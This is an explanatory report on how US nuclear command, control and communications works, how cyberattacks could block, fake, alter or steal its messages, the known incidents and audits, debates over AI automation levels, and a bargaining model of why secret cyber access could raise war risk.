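# Cyberattacks on nuclear command and control, and the argument over automation

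## What does nuclear command and control do, and how much of it is already automatic?

Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, consists of the sensors, computers, radio and cable links, command posts and people that a state relies on to detect an attack and direct its nuclear forces. In the United States, it connects the president with bombers and with ballistic missiles in underground silos and on submarines. *Synthesis Report–NC3 Systems and Strategic Stability* (Hayes, Kampmark and colleagues, 2019) counted nine states with nuclear weapons and fourteen with NC3 systems. The larger figure probably includes allies whose aircraft would carry American bombs. The United States has published the most about its own system, so most of what outsiders know in detail about NC3 concerns that system.

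That system grew in layers. In 1957 the United States and Canada finished a chain of 57 radar stations across the Arctic to watch for Soviet bombers. By then the Soviet Union had built an intercontinental missile that those radars could not detect. New radars followed, then infrared satellites in the 1970s, then more mobile command posts in the 1980s. *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026), a primer from the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, traces how separate military services added and ran these pieces without an overall design. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate of 250 systems on the ground, in the air and in space, many of which the Pentagon is now replacing. They include highly classified systems as well as ordinary telephone lines.

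What all these parts have to do together is easier to state. The Department of Defense, in its *2022 Nuclear Posture Review*, the Biden administration's statement of nuclear policy, lists five functions:

- Detection, warning and attack characterisation: noticing a launch, alerting the people who need to know, and working out who is attacking, with what, and where the weapons will land.
- Adaptive nuclear planning: writing or revising strike plans during a crisis, so that the president has more to choose from than plans prepared in peacetime.
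- Decision-making conferencing: bringing the president and the senior advisers together on a secure call, wherever they happen to be.
- Receiving and executing presidential orders: getting a decision to the crews in a form that they can check and obey.
- Management and direction of forces: keeping weapons and crews ready, and keeping track of what is still working, including after an attack.

A president needs working links to nuclear forces to end a nuclear war as much as to start firing, and the Pentagon's definition of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) covers both starting and ending nuclear operations.

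Two demands apply to all of these functions. The weapons must always work when the president properly orders their use, and nobody must ever be able to use them without such an order, whether by accident or on purpose. Specialists call this the always/never requirement, and Cortino and Murphy describe its two halves as being in opposition. For example, most American nuclear weapons carry permissive action links, electronic locks that stay shut until someone enters the right code. These locks help prevent unauthorized use, but they would also block a proper order if the code could not get through a damaged network. The crew of the Navy's E-6B aircraft can launch the silo missiles by radio if the crews underground have lost contact. This makes a proper order more likely to succeed, but it also adds another place from which somebody could send an improper one.

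### One warning, from satellite to submarine

Suppose Russia fires land-based missiles at the United States. Within minutes of liftoff, infrared satellites in very high orbits detect the heat of the rocket exhaust. The current satellites belong to the Space-Based Infrared System. Once the engines burn out, the missiles coast through space and give off little heat for the satellites to detect. Ground radars in Alaska, Greenland, Britain, Massachusetts and California then track the missiles and measure where they are heading.

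Both streams of data feed into a system called Integrated Tactical Warning/Attack Assessment, which combines them so that officers can judge whether North America is under attack. The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which the United States and Canada run jointly, makes that judgement, but US Strategic Command in Nebraska commands the nuclear weapons. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a study by a former Pentagon space adviser for the Federation of American Scientists, traces this separation of warning from response to the Cold War and explains it as a guard against automatic or accidental launch.

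The assessors look for agreement between two types of sensor that work on different physical principles before they call an attack real, a practice known as dual phenomenology. An infrared satellite detects heat and a radar detects reflected radio waves, so a glint of sunlight that triggers a false detection by the satellite should not trigger one by the radar. The Department of Defense placed more emphasis on the practice after false alarms in 1979 and 1980.

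Dual phenomenology takes time, because the radars cannot confirm a launch until the missile has climbed into their view, some minutes after the satellites have reported it. Some steps can begin before both sensors agree. Hays suggests that an alert from the infrared satellites alone might be enough to wake the president. Radar coverage is also uneven. The United States closed its south-facing warning radars in Texas and Georgia, and in 2021 China tested a weapon of a kind that could approach from the south. A satellite warning of an attack from that direction might have little radar evidence to support it.

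If the warning holds up, officers convene a series of conferences. In the early ones, they weigh the sensor data. A missile attack conference then brings in the president, the secretary of defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the head of Strategic Command. According to the Congressional Research Service (2024), the advisers give the president their assessment of the possible attack, and the head of Strategic Command explains the options. The options come from a library of prepared plans and any plans adapted to the crisis. A military aide who stays near the president carries the plans and communications gear in a briefcase called the "football". The president confirms his identity with codes from a card called the "biscuit".

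The president can order a launch without consulting anyone or getting anyone's agreement, including that of Congress, as Dumbacher points out in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?* This sole authority rests mainly on policy tradition. The Federation of American Scientists, in *All the King's Weapons*, traces its first written form to a 1948 National Security Council document. General John Hyten, a former head of Strategic Command, said his part in the process was to give advice.

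Once the president has decided, the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon works with Strategic Command to turn the decision into an Emergency Action Message, a short encrypted order. They send it along several routes at once, including satellite links and ground and airborne radio, because they expect some to fail. The crews check the message against sealed codes they already hold, and it takes two people to act on it.

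The next step depends on the weapon. Silo crews can fire fastest. Submarine crews stay submerged to avoid revealing their position, so they rely on very low frequency radio, which penetrates seawater. The E-6B can transmit these signals from a long wire trailed behind it. Bomber crews take off or move to positions from which they can leave at once, and they are the only crews a president can call back.

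### How little time there is

A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly from Russia to the United States. A common rough figure for a missile from a submarine off the American coast is about 15 minutes. Hays gives a range of 15 to 30 minutes' warning for an intercontinental attack and "only minutes" for missiles from submarines. In that time, the United States has to detect the attack, confirm it by radar, hold a conference, send and check the order, and launch. For a land-based missile, the usual estimate is that this leaves the president under ten minutes to decide. A submarine attack on Washington would leave very little time. The flight path and the speed of the assessment can change these estimates by several minutes either way.

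The time pressure comes from one option, launch under attack, which means firing after warning of incoming missiles and before they land. (Usage varies. Hays calls this "launch on tactical warning" and uses "launch under attack" for a reply that follows the first explosions.) The case for it rests mostly on the silos, which cannot move and whose locations an attacker knows, so missiles left in them may not survive the hour. The case against it is that nobody can recall or disable an intercontinental missile after launch, so a president who fires on a false warning would start a nuclear war.

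Submarines reduce the pressure to launch quickly. They are hard to find at sea, so they can wait, and they provide most of the confidence in a second strike, which is retaliation by forces that have survived a nuclear attack. A government that trusts its second strike can wait until after the first explosions and find out what has happened before it responds. The United States does not say whether it would wait or launch sooner. According to Hays, its plans contain elements of both, and it is deliberately vague so that no attacker can count on a slow response.

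A second strike requires surviving submarines, but it also requires that someone with the authority to order it survives, knows roughly what has happened, and can reach the crews. A decapitation attack tries to kill the leaders, or cut them off from their forces, before they can order retaliation. Fear of such an attack explains much of what looks like excess in American NC3. The United States has a spare command centre inside a mountain in Pennsylvania and a fleet of converted airliners, the E-4B, from which a president could run a war. If the ground centres fail, a general or admiral on an airborne command post can direct nuclear operations under rules that remain classified. In the 1960s the Air Force developed a missile that carried a radio transmitter instead of a warhead, so that it could broadcast launch orders from the sky if other links failed. Despite these backups, many of the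 most important sites are still clustered around Washington and Colorado Springs.

### What counts as a cyberattack

A cyberattack uses computers or networks to steal, alter or block information, and it could do all three to any message in the sequence above. For example, an intruder who copies a report from an infrared satellite learns something about what American sensors can detect. If he can change the report, he may be able to add false missiles or remove real ones. If he can only delay it, the officers at NORAD lose minutes they need.

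Jamming differs from a cyberattack in that it requires no access to a computer. The attacker transmits noise that drowns out a radio signal, and the link normally recovers when the noise stops. Physical attack damages or destroys the equipment, whether with a bomb on a command post, a weapon against a satellite, or the electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion, a burst of energy that can ruin electronics over a wide area. General Hyten was referring to physical attack when he called the infrared warning satellites "big, fat, juicy targets". The Department of Defense also lists cyber threats separately from space-based threats and electromagnetic pulse.

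The distinction is clear in principle but can be hard to apply inside a command post, where a silent link looks much the same whichever of the three caused it. It still matters for any argument about automation because the remedies differ. For example, better software may keep out an intruder, but it will not protect a radar from a warhead.

### Five levels of automation

People who argue about "automating" nuclear command often have quite different machines in mind. Five levels cover most of what they propose:

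1. Fixed-rule processing of sensor data. A computer applies rules that engineers wrote in advance, for example to pick a missile's track out of radar clutter.
2. Automated cyber defence. Software spots an intrusion or a fault in the network and blocks it, or routes messages around it, without waiting for an operator.
3. AI assessment of warnings. A machine-learning model, which derives its rules from examples instead of getting them from a programmer, estimates whether a signal is a real missile or whether several signals add up to an attack.
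4. AI recommendation of responses. Software proposes or ranks what commanders or the president might do.
5. Automatic launch. A machine fires the weapons, or sends a valid order to fire them, although no person has taken a required step.

The levels are numbered roughly in order from sensor to weapon, not by danger, and a state could adopt one level without the one below it. Hays separately ranks AI uses in NC3 by risk. His highest category includes launch without human authorisation, warning assessments that drive a launch decision but come from models nobody can inspect, and AI advice that people under time pressure treat as authoritative. Machines at levels 3 and 4, where a person still formally gives the order, can therefore belong in the same risk category as one at level 5.

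Fixed-rule processing is in use and is about as old as NC3 itself. In the 1950s the United States built an air-defence network called SAGE, whose computers processed radar data and guided interceptors towards Soviet bombers. The first missile-warning radars used automatic signal processing because human operators could not sort the returns unaided, and the satellites of the 1970s automatically recognised the infrared signature of a missile plume. Since the early Cold War, a machine would therefore have filtered any missile warning before it reached an American president. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, an article for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, calls today's warning systems semi-automated because computers detect and track while people interpret.

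Less is publicly known about automated cyber defence. Malware filters and intrusion alarms are routine on large networks, including military ones, but the government does not publish how much of this software runs inside NC3 or how far it may act alone. Congress has required the Pentagon to assess the cyber resilience of NC3 every year, and in the defence act for fiscal 2024 it also required a cyber defence plan based on actual threats. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the Pentagon's office for long-range technology, is researching more advanced software agents that would detect a disruption and repair the network faster than people could. Level 2 therefore probably exists, but only in simple forms so far.

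The US military is developing AI to assess warnings. In 2024 the arms manufacturer Northrop Grumman was working on machine-learning software for the Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is likely to be a missile, so that operators see fewer false tracks. The Missile Defense Agency has experimented with algorithms that pick out missile trajectories in cluttered surroundings. In 2026, Agahi reports, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced plans for technology that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence data and find connections that analysts might miss.

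Some of this is close to the old fixed-rule filtering, and no public evidence shows that a model of this kind already helps to decide whether the United States is under attack. Within level 3, Agahi also distinguishes identifying an object from judging whether a launch is a threat. A model may be good at telling a missile from debris, but it may not have the political and military context needed to judge the threat.

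There is interest in using AI to recommend responses, but the public record shows no working system. Strategic Command has begun to explore AI, and General Anthony Cotton, who led it at the time, told the Senate in 2025 that the command would use it "to enable and accelerate human decision-making", with people keeping authority over it. Yet according to Hays, the United States has not explicitly decided to put AI at the critical decision points of NC3, partly out of prudence and partly out of ambivalence. The 2022 review promises "advanced decision support technology", which could mean anything from a clearer screen to software that ranks strike options.

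As far as outsiders can tell, the United States has no automatic launch system, and official policy is against one. The Soviet Union came closer with a system called Perimeter. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review commits the United States to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to begin or end nuclear use. The word "informing" extends the commitment beyond the launch to the warnings and advice that reach the president. AI can still be used in that work as long as a person stays involved, and the policy doesn't specify how much checking the person must do.

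Congress also stated in the defence act for fiscal 2025 that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including "the principle requiring positive human actions in execution" of a president's decision. The Congressional Research Service describes this as a statement of policy. A later Congress could drop it, and a new administration can rewrite the posture review.

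## What could a cyberattack on it do, and what has happened so far?

A cyberattack on NC3 could let an intruder block a warning or an order, create a false warning, issue or alter an order, or steal plans.

The likelihood of each one is a matter of judgement, because there is no series of past attacks from which to calculate odds. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer (2018) knew of no publicly disclosed cyberattack on a nuclear weapons system when they wrote *Nuclear Weapons in the New Cyber Age* for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit that works to reduce nuclear dangers. They drew on a study group of former officials, military leaders and technical experts, which examined four scenarios it considered plausible. Without known attacks on nuclear systems to study, the group relied on evidence from accidents and from hacks in other fields.

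### Blocking a warning or an order

An intruder could try to cut the radar data sent to NORAD, the president's conference call, the launch order sent to the crews, or the crews' links to their missiles. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer add that an intruder could also cut the channels between governments. In one of their scenarios, Russian commanders receive an unlikely warning of incoming missiles and cannot reach their American counterparts to ask about it. They also think a state would be more likely to use hackers to hide a real attack from the warning systems than to fake an attack.

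The main obstacle to an attacker is redundancy. Each order is sent by several routes, and the launch control centres, the underground posts from which crews command the missiles, also back each other up. *Assessing Priorities towards Achieving Dependable and Secure Computing* (Borja, 2020) describes this arrangement in the American land-based missile force. Each centre normally controls about ten missiles, but any one of them can take over a squadron of fifty. To stop an order, an intruder would have to block every route at once, and the routes run on different equipment. Delaying an order would be easier, and could be enough because so few minutes are available.

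Backups also help less when they share a weakness. Engineers call it a common-mode failure when one cause disables several supposedly independent safeguards. Parts of NC3 share a dependence on the electric grid, which defence officials do not control. A component or piece of software used in several links would be another shared weakness.

Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer consider a loss of communications plausible, partly because cruder attacks have caused it elsewhere. In 2015, attackers who hit Ukraine's power grid also flooded the power company's customer phone lines, so callers could not find out about the blackout. In 2003, a fast-spreading worm called Slammer blanked the safety displays at the Davis-Besse nuclear power station in Ohio for five hours. Slammer did this by using up the network's capacity, which required no knowledge of reactors. Neither network was as isolated as NC3, so these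 cases are better evidence of what overload can do than of how an attacker would gain the access needed to cause it.

### Creating a false warning

To create a false warning, an attacker would have to compromise the sensors, the links that carry their data, or the computers that combine it. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer suggest that someone could tamper with infrared sensors before the manufacturer delivers them, or feed false alerts into the warning computers. Dual phenomenology, the practice of checking for a missile attack with both satellites and radar, makes both harder. The attacker would have to fake satellite and radar evidence that agreed in time and place, or corrupt the system that combines them.

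False warnings have reached commanders without a cyberattack. In 1980 a faulty computer chip at NORAD produced a warning of missiles heading for the United States, and in 1983 a Soviet system mistook sunlight on clouds for five missiles. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer say a cyberattack could "absolutely" do the same, though they grant that the warning systems are well protected. They think the most plausible culprit would be a non-state group or some third party. Their evidence is weaker than "absolutely" suggests. The two accidents show that false data can reach a commander's screen, but not that an outsider could put it there, and in both cases people recognised the error in time.

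Bruce Blair considered corrupted warning data an especially grave danger. He commanded Minuteman missiles as an Air Force officer in the 1970s, and later became a Princeton researcher and a campaigner for abolishing nuclear weapons. In a New York Times article, also published in Asharq Al-Awsat as *Why Our Nuclear Weapons Can Be Hacked* (2017), he wrote that the president would have three to six minutes to decide, which leaves little time to check whether hackers have altered the data.

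Lieutenant General Jack Weinstein, then a senior Air Force officer for nuclear matters, rejected the idea that a false alarm could lead to a launch. In VICE News' *The plan to make America's nukes great again could go horribly wrong*, he said there were "many different levels of safeguards" and a rigid system for executing orders. Safeguards on execution address only part of that risk. They stop an improper order, but a president who believed a false warning could give a proper one.

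### Issuing or altering an order

An intruder would face the greatest obstacles in forging a launch order, which the crews or the missiles themselves would have to accept as genuine. The sealed codes and the two-person rule guard against this, and Borja notes that the crews in a launch control centre do not hold all the codes required to fire their own missiles. The president's authorisation code reportedly exists only in physical form, so no one could copy it from a computer. Altering a genuine order in transit would only block it, because a crew that found the codes wrong would refuse to act.

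Blair described a further safeguard in a 2010 Time article, *Could Terrorists Launch America's Nuclear Missiles?* He wrote that the silo missiles would not launch until about half an hour after an illicit command, so that other crews could cancel it. American missiles also stay aimed at the open ocean in peacetime, although Blair pointed out that a rogue crew or an intruder could retarget them with a few keystrokes.

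The security of unlock codes depends on the people who keep them. In 1993, according to Blair, unauthorised people aboard an EC-135 airborne command post had access to the book of unlock codes because its custodian had mishandled it. An outsider with a custodian's help would have a much easier task than one working alone.

Even so, Blair called a launch by hackers a "remote, worst-case scenario" and acknowledged that the Pentagon dismissed it. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer also rate a forged launch order as less credible than their other scenarios, though they think the risk may grow. They worry more that hackers could disable the security systems at a base in Europe that stores American bombs, helping accomplices steal one. Such a theft would bypass NC3 almost entirely.

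### Stealing plans

A spy would look for strike plans, system designs or records of what leaders have discussed. In *Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat* (2013), the Defense Science Board, a committee of outside experts that advises the Pentagon, described "staggering losses of system design information" by the Pentagon and its contractors. The thieves also learned how American forces use their systems, including which processes run automatically and which people control. The Board was considering military information in general and did not say that nuclear plans were among the losses.

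An attacker could do harm just by stealing information. According to *Cyber Risk Across the U.S. Nuclear Enterprise*, a 2021 essay in the Texas National Security Review, leaders in a crisis want to keep their options open, and a leak of their deliberations could push them towards one course of action. The essay also discusses the danger of an intruder altering the databases used in nuclear planning. The plans would then rest on wrong information, and the planners might not notice.

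Theft of war plans is probably the most likely of the four effects, though this is inferred from espionage against other military networks, since no theft of American nuclear war plans by hackers is publicly known. Isolation and encryption protect both plans and orders, but redundancy protects only orders, because each extra copy or link gives a thief another chance to steal the plans. A thief also needs only one copy and can take it at any time, whereas someone trying to block an order has to succeed within a few particular minutes. Defenders who find an intruder in the network may be unable to tell whether he meant to spy or to sabotage, which is one reason hacking could worsen a crisis.

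### Ways into an isolated system

The strongest protection for American NC3 is that much of it is not connected to outside networks. Many of its links are dedicated wires between two fixed points. *Cyber Risk Across the U.S. Nuclear Enterprise* reports that many senior military leaders consider the cyber threat to today's system "fairly minimal", and attributes this to the system's separation from the rest of the military and civilian world. This separation, called an air gap, keeps out attackers who have only an internet connection, but people, spare parts and software still have to cross it.

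Attackers could get in through the supply chain. In an operation that American intelligence called Gunman, Soviet agents tampered with 16 IBM typewriters in the American embassy in Moscow and the mission in Leningrad, starting in the late 1970s, so that every keystroke went to Soviet intelligence. The United States learned of it only through a tip from a friendly intelligence service, according to the Defense Science Board, which also found counterfeit parts throughout military systems. Secure factories make many key nuclear weapon components, but Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer warn against assuming that NC3 parts have the same protection.

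Maintenance is another route, because technicians have to connect test equipment, load software and replace hardware. In 2008 an infected flash drive led to a serious breach of the Pentagon's classified networks. Experts think that the Stuxnet worm, which wrecked centrifuges at an Iranian uranium-enrichment plant, also arrived on a USB stick. Such upkeep can go on for years. The Royal Navy chose a customised version of Windows XP for Britain's missile submarines in 2008, and Microsoft ended security updates for XP in 2014, though VICE News reports that the submarines had special safeguards. *Hacking UK Trident*, a paper by the think tank BASIC, lists the possible consequences of a successful attack on these submarines, from a useless patrol to, at the extreme, a nuclear exchange.

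Satellites depend on ground stations, which send them commands and receive their data. These stations have staff, suppliers and computers like any other large facility. Someone who gets into a station's network may be able to disrupt a satellite's service without attacking the satellite itself.

Attackers can also reach nuclear networks through conventional ones that share equipment with them. Some American satellites carry both conventional and nuclear communications, and Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer report uncertainty about how far the critical nuclear systems can be separated from the rest. An attacker who meant to disrupt only conventional forces might reach NC3 by accident.

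Insiders can defeat many of these barriers because they already have clearances and access. A careless employee who connects the wrong device can do the same damage as a traitor. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that designs and builds American warheads, started a programme against insider threats in 2014. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reports that NNSA has not fully implemented it.

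### The two incidents closest to a launch order

The case most closely tied to launch orders is a security weakness from the 1990s, which no attack is known to have exploited. According to Blair's 2010 article, a Pentagon-led investigation found an unprotected electronic back door into the naval network that broadcasts launch orders to submarines. In 2017 he wrote that outside hackers could have used the flaw to take control of an important radio transmitter in Maine. After the discovery, he wrote, the Navy changed its procedures so that submarine crews would accept an unexpected launch order only if a second source confirmed it.

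Blair said he learned of this from interviews with military officials, but he did not name the officials or cite any document. His two accounts agree on the main points, but since both are his, the story still depends on his unnamed sources. An attacker who controlled the transmitter would also have needed valid codes to start a war.

The second incident is much better documented. Shortly before 2 a.m. on 23 October 2010, crews at F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming lost contact with 50 Minuteman III missiles for about 45 minutes. Those missiles were a ninth of the American land-based force, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon cites hardware glitch in ICBM outage* (2010).

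The Air Force explained the failure within days. *No Significant Threat From Missile Communication Glitch, Officials Say* (Cronk, 2010), a report by the Pentagon's news service, quotes a spokesman who said one launch control centre "didn't wait to take its turn". The squadron's five centres regularly send electronic queries to check each missile's condition. When the queries fell out of step, messages collided, which the spokesman compared in Air & Space Forces Magazine to 50 people talking at once on one walkie-talkie channel. The crews recovered by isolating the fault and moving control of all 50 missiles to one centre.

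According to Air Force documents and transcripts of that night's phone calls, which VICE News later reviewed, the trouble came from a circuit card that a maintenance worker had installed about ten hours earlier. The card had come loose, leaving a gap of a sixteenth of an inch. Air Force investigators also found two similar outages in 1998. This evidence points to an equipment fault, and Blair, too, gave the circuit card as the cause.

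Blair and the Air Force disagreed about how dangerous the outage had been. The Air Force pointed out that an airborne crew could still have launched the missiles on the president's order. It also said there had been no danger of an unauthorised launch, citing backup safety systems in general terms. Guards checked the silos with television cameras, and physical inspections took several more hours. Blair objected that for 45 minutes the underground crews could not have seen or cancelled an illicit launch command, while the missiles' launch delay lasted only about 30 minutes. The airborne crew's ability to launch addresses the "always" half of the always/never requirement but not the "never" half, which was Blair's concern.

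The outage was also a common-mode failure. The five launch control centres exist partly to back each other up, but one loose card cut off all of them because they shared a network. A hacker who caused the same fault would have had the same effect, though nothing in the public record shows whether a hacker could have done so.

### What the investigations found

President Obama ordered an inquiry into whether hackers could do something similar or worse. It produced an 88-page report, *Red Domino*, in December 2011. The report remains classified, and people with knowledge of it have given conflicting accounts. Blair, citing officials involved in the investigation, wrote that the missile silos had internet connections through which hackers could have shut down the missiles' guidance systems, and that repairs would have taken days or weeks. But Robert Morris, a retired Air Force colonel who co-wrote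 the report, told VICE News that "everything came back clean".

Morris has the advantage of having written part of the report, while Blair relied on what others told him. They may also have disagreed about what counts as a serious flaw. If Blair was right, the supposedly isolated missile force had connections that its operators had overlooked, and an attacker might have been able to disable missiles but not launch them.

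In 2013, a Defense Science Board task force reported on the resilience of American military systems, after hearing more than 50 briefings over 18 months. It sorted attackers into six tiers. Those in the lowest two mostly use known flaws, while those in the top two can spend billions of dollars and several years creating flaws in systems that are otherwise well protected. The task force placed only a few countries in the top two tiers, such as the United States, China and Russia.

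The Board reported that the military regularly tested the reliability and readiness of its nuclear forces, but had not assessed most of the systems end to end against a top-tier cyberattack. An Air Force study in 2007 had covered part of the question, for land-based missiles only. The Board's finding leaves open whether the arsenal is vulnerable, though people often cite it as proof that it is. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's leaders, for instance, use the Board's findings to call the weapons' vulnerability a "chilling reality".

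The Board had more damning evidence about military networks in general. In exercises, small Pentagon teams playing the enemy used attack tools that anyone could download, and caused so much disruption that organisers typically had to restart without the hacking. The Board concluded that no defence could reliably stop a top-tier attacker. It still expected nuclear deterrence to hold, because the few states with such skills had much to lose and the United States could probably identify whoever launched an attack of that size. That reasoning predates AI-assisted hacking, which may put advanced methods within reach of more groups.

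In 2017 the Board called for an immediate programme to certify nuclear forces and NC3 against cyberattack, including attacks through suppliers and insiders. It also called for an annual assessment, which Congress has since required. Federal News Network reported that the Board advised against making future weapons "networked by default".

GAO's 2018 review of new weapons found that testers using fairly simple tools had taken control of systems and mostly gone unnoticed, partly because of poor password management and unencrypted communications. Borja reports that GAO staff confirmed the review included nuclear weapon systems. GAO did not say which ones, or whether the testers had broken into any of them, so the finding does not show that NC3 had the same faults.

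Secret systems can also be poorly maintained. In 2018 the Pentagon's inspector general, its internal auditor, published an audit of five sites that hold information on missile defence. Euronews (2018) reported that administrators at three of them had fallen behind on fixing known vulnerabilities on classified networks and had still not fixed a critical flaw dating from 1990. Missile defence is separate from NC3, although the two share some sensors.

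More recent findings are harder to interpret. The inspector general of the Department of War (the Pentagon's secondary name since 2025) published *Audit of Cyber Vulnerabilities Impacting Department of the Air Force* in May 2026, but much of it is secret. The audit's three recommendations are addressed to Air Force civil engineers, which suggests that it dealt with bases and their utilities. Air Force managers had agreed on how to respond, but the inspector general had not yet confirmed that any of the work was complete.

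### Attacks on neighbouring systems

The incidents with real intruders all involved systems further removed from NC3. The 2022 attack on Viasat, an American satellite company, is the most instructive because it shows how hackers can block satellite communications by attacking systems on the ground. On 24 February, the day Russia invaded Ukraine, intruders got into the management network of Viasat's KA-SAT broadband service and sent harmful commands to customers' modems, according to the company. Tens of thousands of modems in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe lost their connection. Viasat found no sign that the intruders had interfered with the satellite. The United States, Britain and the European Union blamed Russia.

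The KA-SAT attack shows that a state will attack a satellite network at the start of a war, and that the effects can spread well beyond the country it is fighting. It does not show how vulnerable military satellites are, because KA-SAT was a commercial service that reached customers through mass-produced modems and carried no nuclear orders.

Hackers are known to have broken into NNSA's own networks twice. In 2020, hackers hid malicious code in an update to network-management software from the company SolarWinds, and thousands of customers installed it. The Energy Department said the code reached "business networks only" and did not affect NNSA's essential national security work. In July 2025, hackers exploited a previously unknown flaw in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, and NNSA was again a victim. The Energy Department said the attack affected a very small number of systems.

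Both accounts come from the victim. *Cyber Risk Across the U.S. Nuclear Enterprise* treats the 2020 statement with some caution, because security specialists have often found hidden links between supposedly separate business networks and critical ones. Still, NNSA makes and maintains warheads but does not transmit launch orders, so even a deeper intrusion there would have been a different problem from an attack on NC3.

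An intruder at NNSA could do harm more slowly. The agency judges the reliability of ageing warheads largely through computer simulation, and corrupted data could mislead its scientists. It also makes some parts with computer-controlled machines. An intruder could tamper with a machine so that it produces slightly faulty parts, though inspectors would probably catch them.

GAO's *Nuclear Weapons Cybersecurity* (2022) assessed whether NNSA followed six basic practices for managing cyber risk, such as assigning responsibilities and monitoring risks continuously. NNSA had fully adopted four of them for its ordinary computers, including those used in weapons design, but none for its manufacturing equipment and building controls. It had taken up most of the practices for computer technology in or touching the weapons, but had no strategy for the particular threats to that technology. Three of NNSA's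 seven main contractors did not think their contracts required them to oversee their subcontractors' cybersecurity.

NNSA accepted all nine of GAO's recommendations, and GAO has since recorded them all as implemented. Most of the work was writing new directives, plans and contract rules, which are necessary but do not show how well the equipment would withstand an attack.

A second audit, GAO's *Nuclear Weapons Cybersecurity* (2023), found that NNSA was still working on a list of the systems it needed to protect. NNSA estimated that its manufacturing and control equipment alone could include hundreds of thousands of them. Its officials told GAO that current warheads generally contain little vulnerable computer technology because they are old, but that warheads due to enter the stockpile after 2030 may contain more.

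### Why officials are confident, and what outsiders cannot check

Officials have substantial grounds for confidence in NC3, including its isolation, redundancy, launch codes and frequent testing. The Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*, a study of Strategic Command's testing rules, mentions yearly launches commanded from the air and simulated launches of Minuteman missiles twice a year. General Weinstein also cited the expertise in the national laboratories and the Air Force when he told VICE News that hacking was "not something I'm concerned about".

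Isolation is a better argument than test launches that the system is safe from hackers. A test launch shows that equipment works when nobody is interfering with it, and malicious code could lie dormant through many such tests. But part of the isolation comes from the age of the system, which the Pentagon is now replacing. The 2018 Nuclear Posture Review called NC3 "assured and effective". Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer reply that this could at best have been true when the Pentagon wrote it. Gebara (2026) also acknowledged the danger in Air Force testimony to a House subcommittee, naming cyber capabilities among the adversary advances that could bring sudden strategic shifts.

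Outsiders cannot settle the matter because the evidence is secret. The military does not publish figures on how reliably NC3 performs in tests, and the Nautilus Institute concludes that the overall probability of carrying out a proper nuclear order is unknown. The public also does not know which connections to other networks remain, or whether anyone has ever got in. Both sides would have reason to keep an intrusion secret, the victim to hide its weakness and the intruder to keep his access, so the lack of a publicly known attack is weak evidence that none has happened. Outsiders know even less about the systems of Russia, China and the other nuclear states.

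The Pentagon's inspector general publishes little on the subject. Its *Evaluation of DoD's Ability to Maintain Command and Control of Nuclear Forces* (2025) examined how well command would survive a nuclear attack, but the office released only a notice that the report was classified and that no redacted version was available.

On 12 January 2026 the same office, the DoW Office of Inspector General, announced a review that deals directly with hacking, the *Audit of Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications Cybersecurity* (2026). It is meant to assess how effectively the Pentagon has reduced cyber risks to "high-risk" NC3 systems, a category the announcement does not define. This is more useful than checking whether the right plans exist, because it examines whether the protections work. The inspector general appears to have published no results by early December 2026, and the findings may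 be classified too.

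## Why would hacking these systems make nuclear war more likely?

In *Thermonuclear Cyberwar*, Gartzke and Lindsay (2016) argue that a state that can secretly disable its enemy's nuclear command may make war more likely in a nuclear crisis, even though that ability might seem to make the state safer. Their paper, published in the Journal of Cybersecurity in 2017, starts from a difference between nuclear weapons and cyber weapons.

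A nuclear state deters attack by letting its enemies see what it has. It loses little by doing so, because an enemy who knows all about a missile still cannot reliably stop it. Even the Soviet Union, which kept most military matters secret, paraded its missiles through Red Square and let American satellites watch its bases.

A cyber weapon usually works only while it stays hidden, because it relies on a flaw that the victim can usually repair once they learn of it. The Stuxnet worm took years and hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, but engineers patched the flaws it used within weeks of its discovery.

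A government with secret access to an enemy's NC3 cannot use that advantage as a threat. The enemy will suspect a bluff if the threat is vague, and will know what to fix if it is detailed enough to be convincing. Gartzke and Lindsay call this the cyber commitment problem and compare it to Japan's position before Pearl Harbor, when a warning to the United States would have ruined the attack.

There is some evidence that governments want this kind of advantage. During the Cold War, an East German intelligence officer obtained documents on Canopy Wing, an alleged American programme that included plans to block Soviet communications just before an attack and to give Soviet aircraft and submarines false orders in computer-simulated voices. Gartzke and Lindsay doubt that the United States would have carried out these plans without also striking Soviet nuclear forces, because the Soviets would have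 recovered and expected the worst.

### A worked example

A hidden advantage can lead to war, as this example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose two states both claim a territory worth 100 to each of them, and a clash would do 10 worth of damage to each side, whoever won. The attacker has secretly broken into the defender's command network and thinks this gives it a 0.6 chance of winning. The defender suspects nothing and puts the attacker's chance at 0.1.

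- The attacker expects to gain 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 by fighting, so it will not settle for less than 50.
- The defender expects to gain 0.9 × 100 − 10 = 80 by fighting, so it will give up at most 20.

No division of the territory satisfies both sides. Now suppose the attacker reveals its access and the defender repairs the flaw. Both sides then put the attacker's chance of winning at 0.1, and the attacker expects to gain 0.1 × 100 − 10 = 0 by fighting. Any deal that gives the attacker between 0 and 20 is now better for both sides than fighting. But the attacker has no reason to reveal its access, because it would give up an expected gain of 50 from fighting for a deal worth at most 20.

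In general, a deal exists if the two sides' combined costs are at least the value of the prize multiplied by the gap between their estimates. Here the costs total 20, but the prize of 100 multiplied by the gap of 0.5 is 50, so there is no deal. With these costs, the two sides could have disagreed by up to 0.2 and still found a deal.

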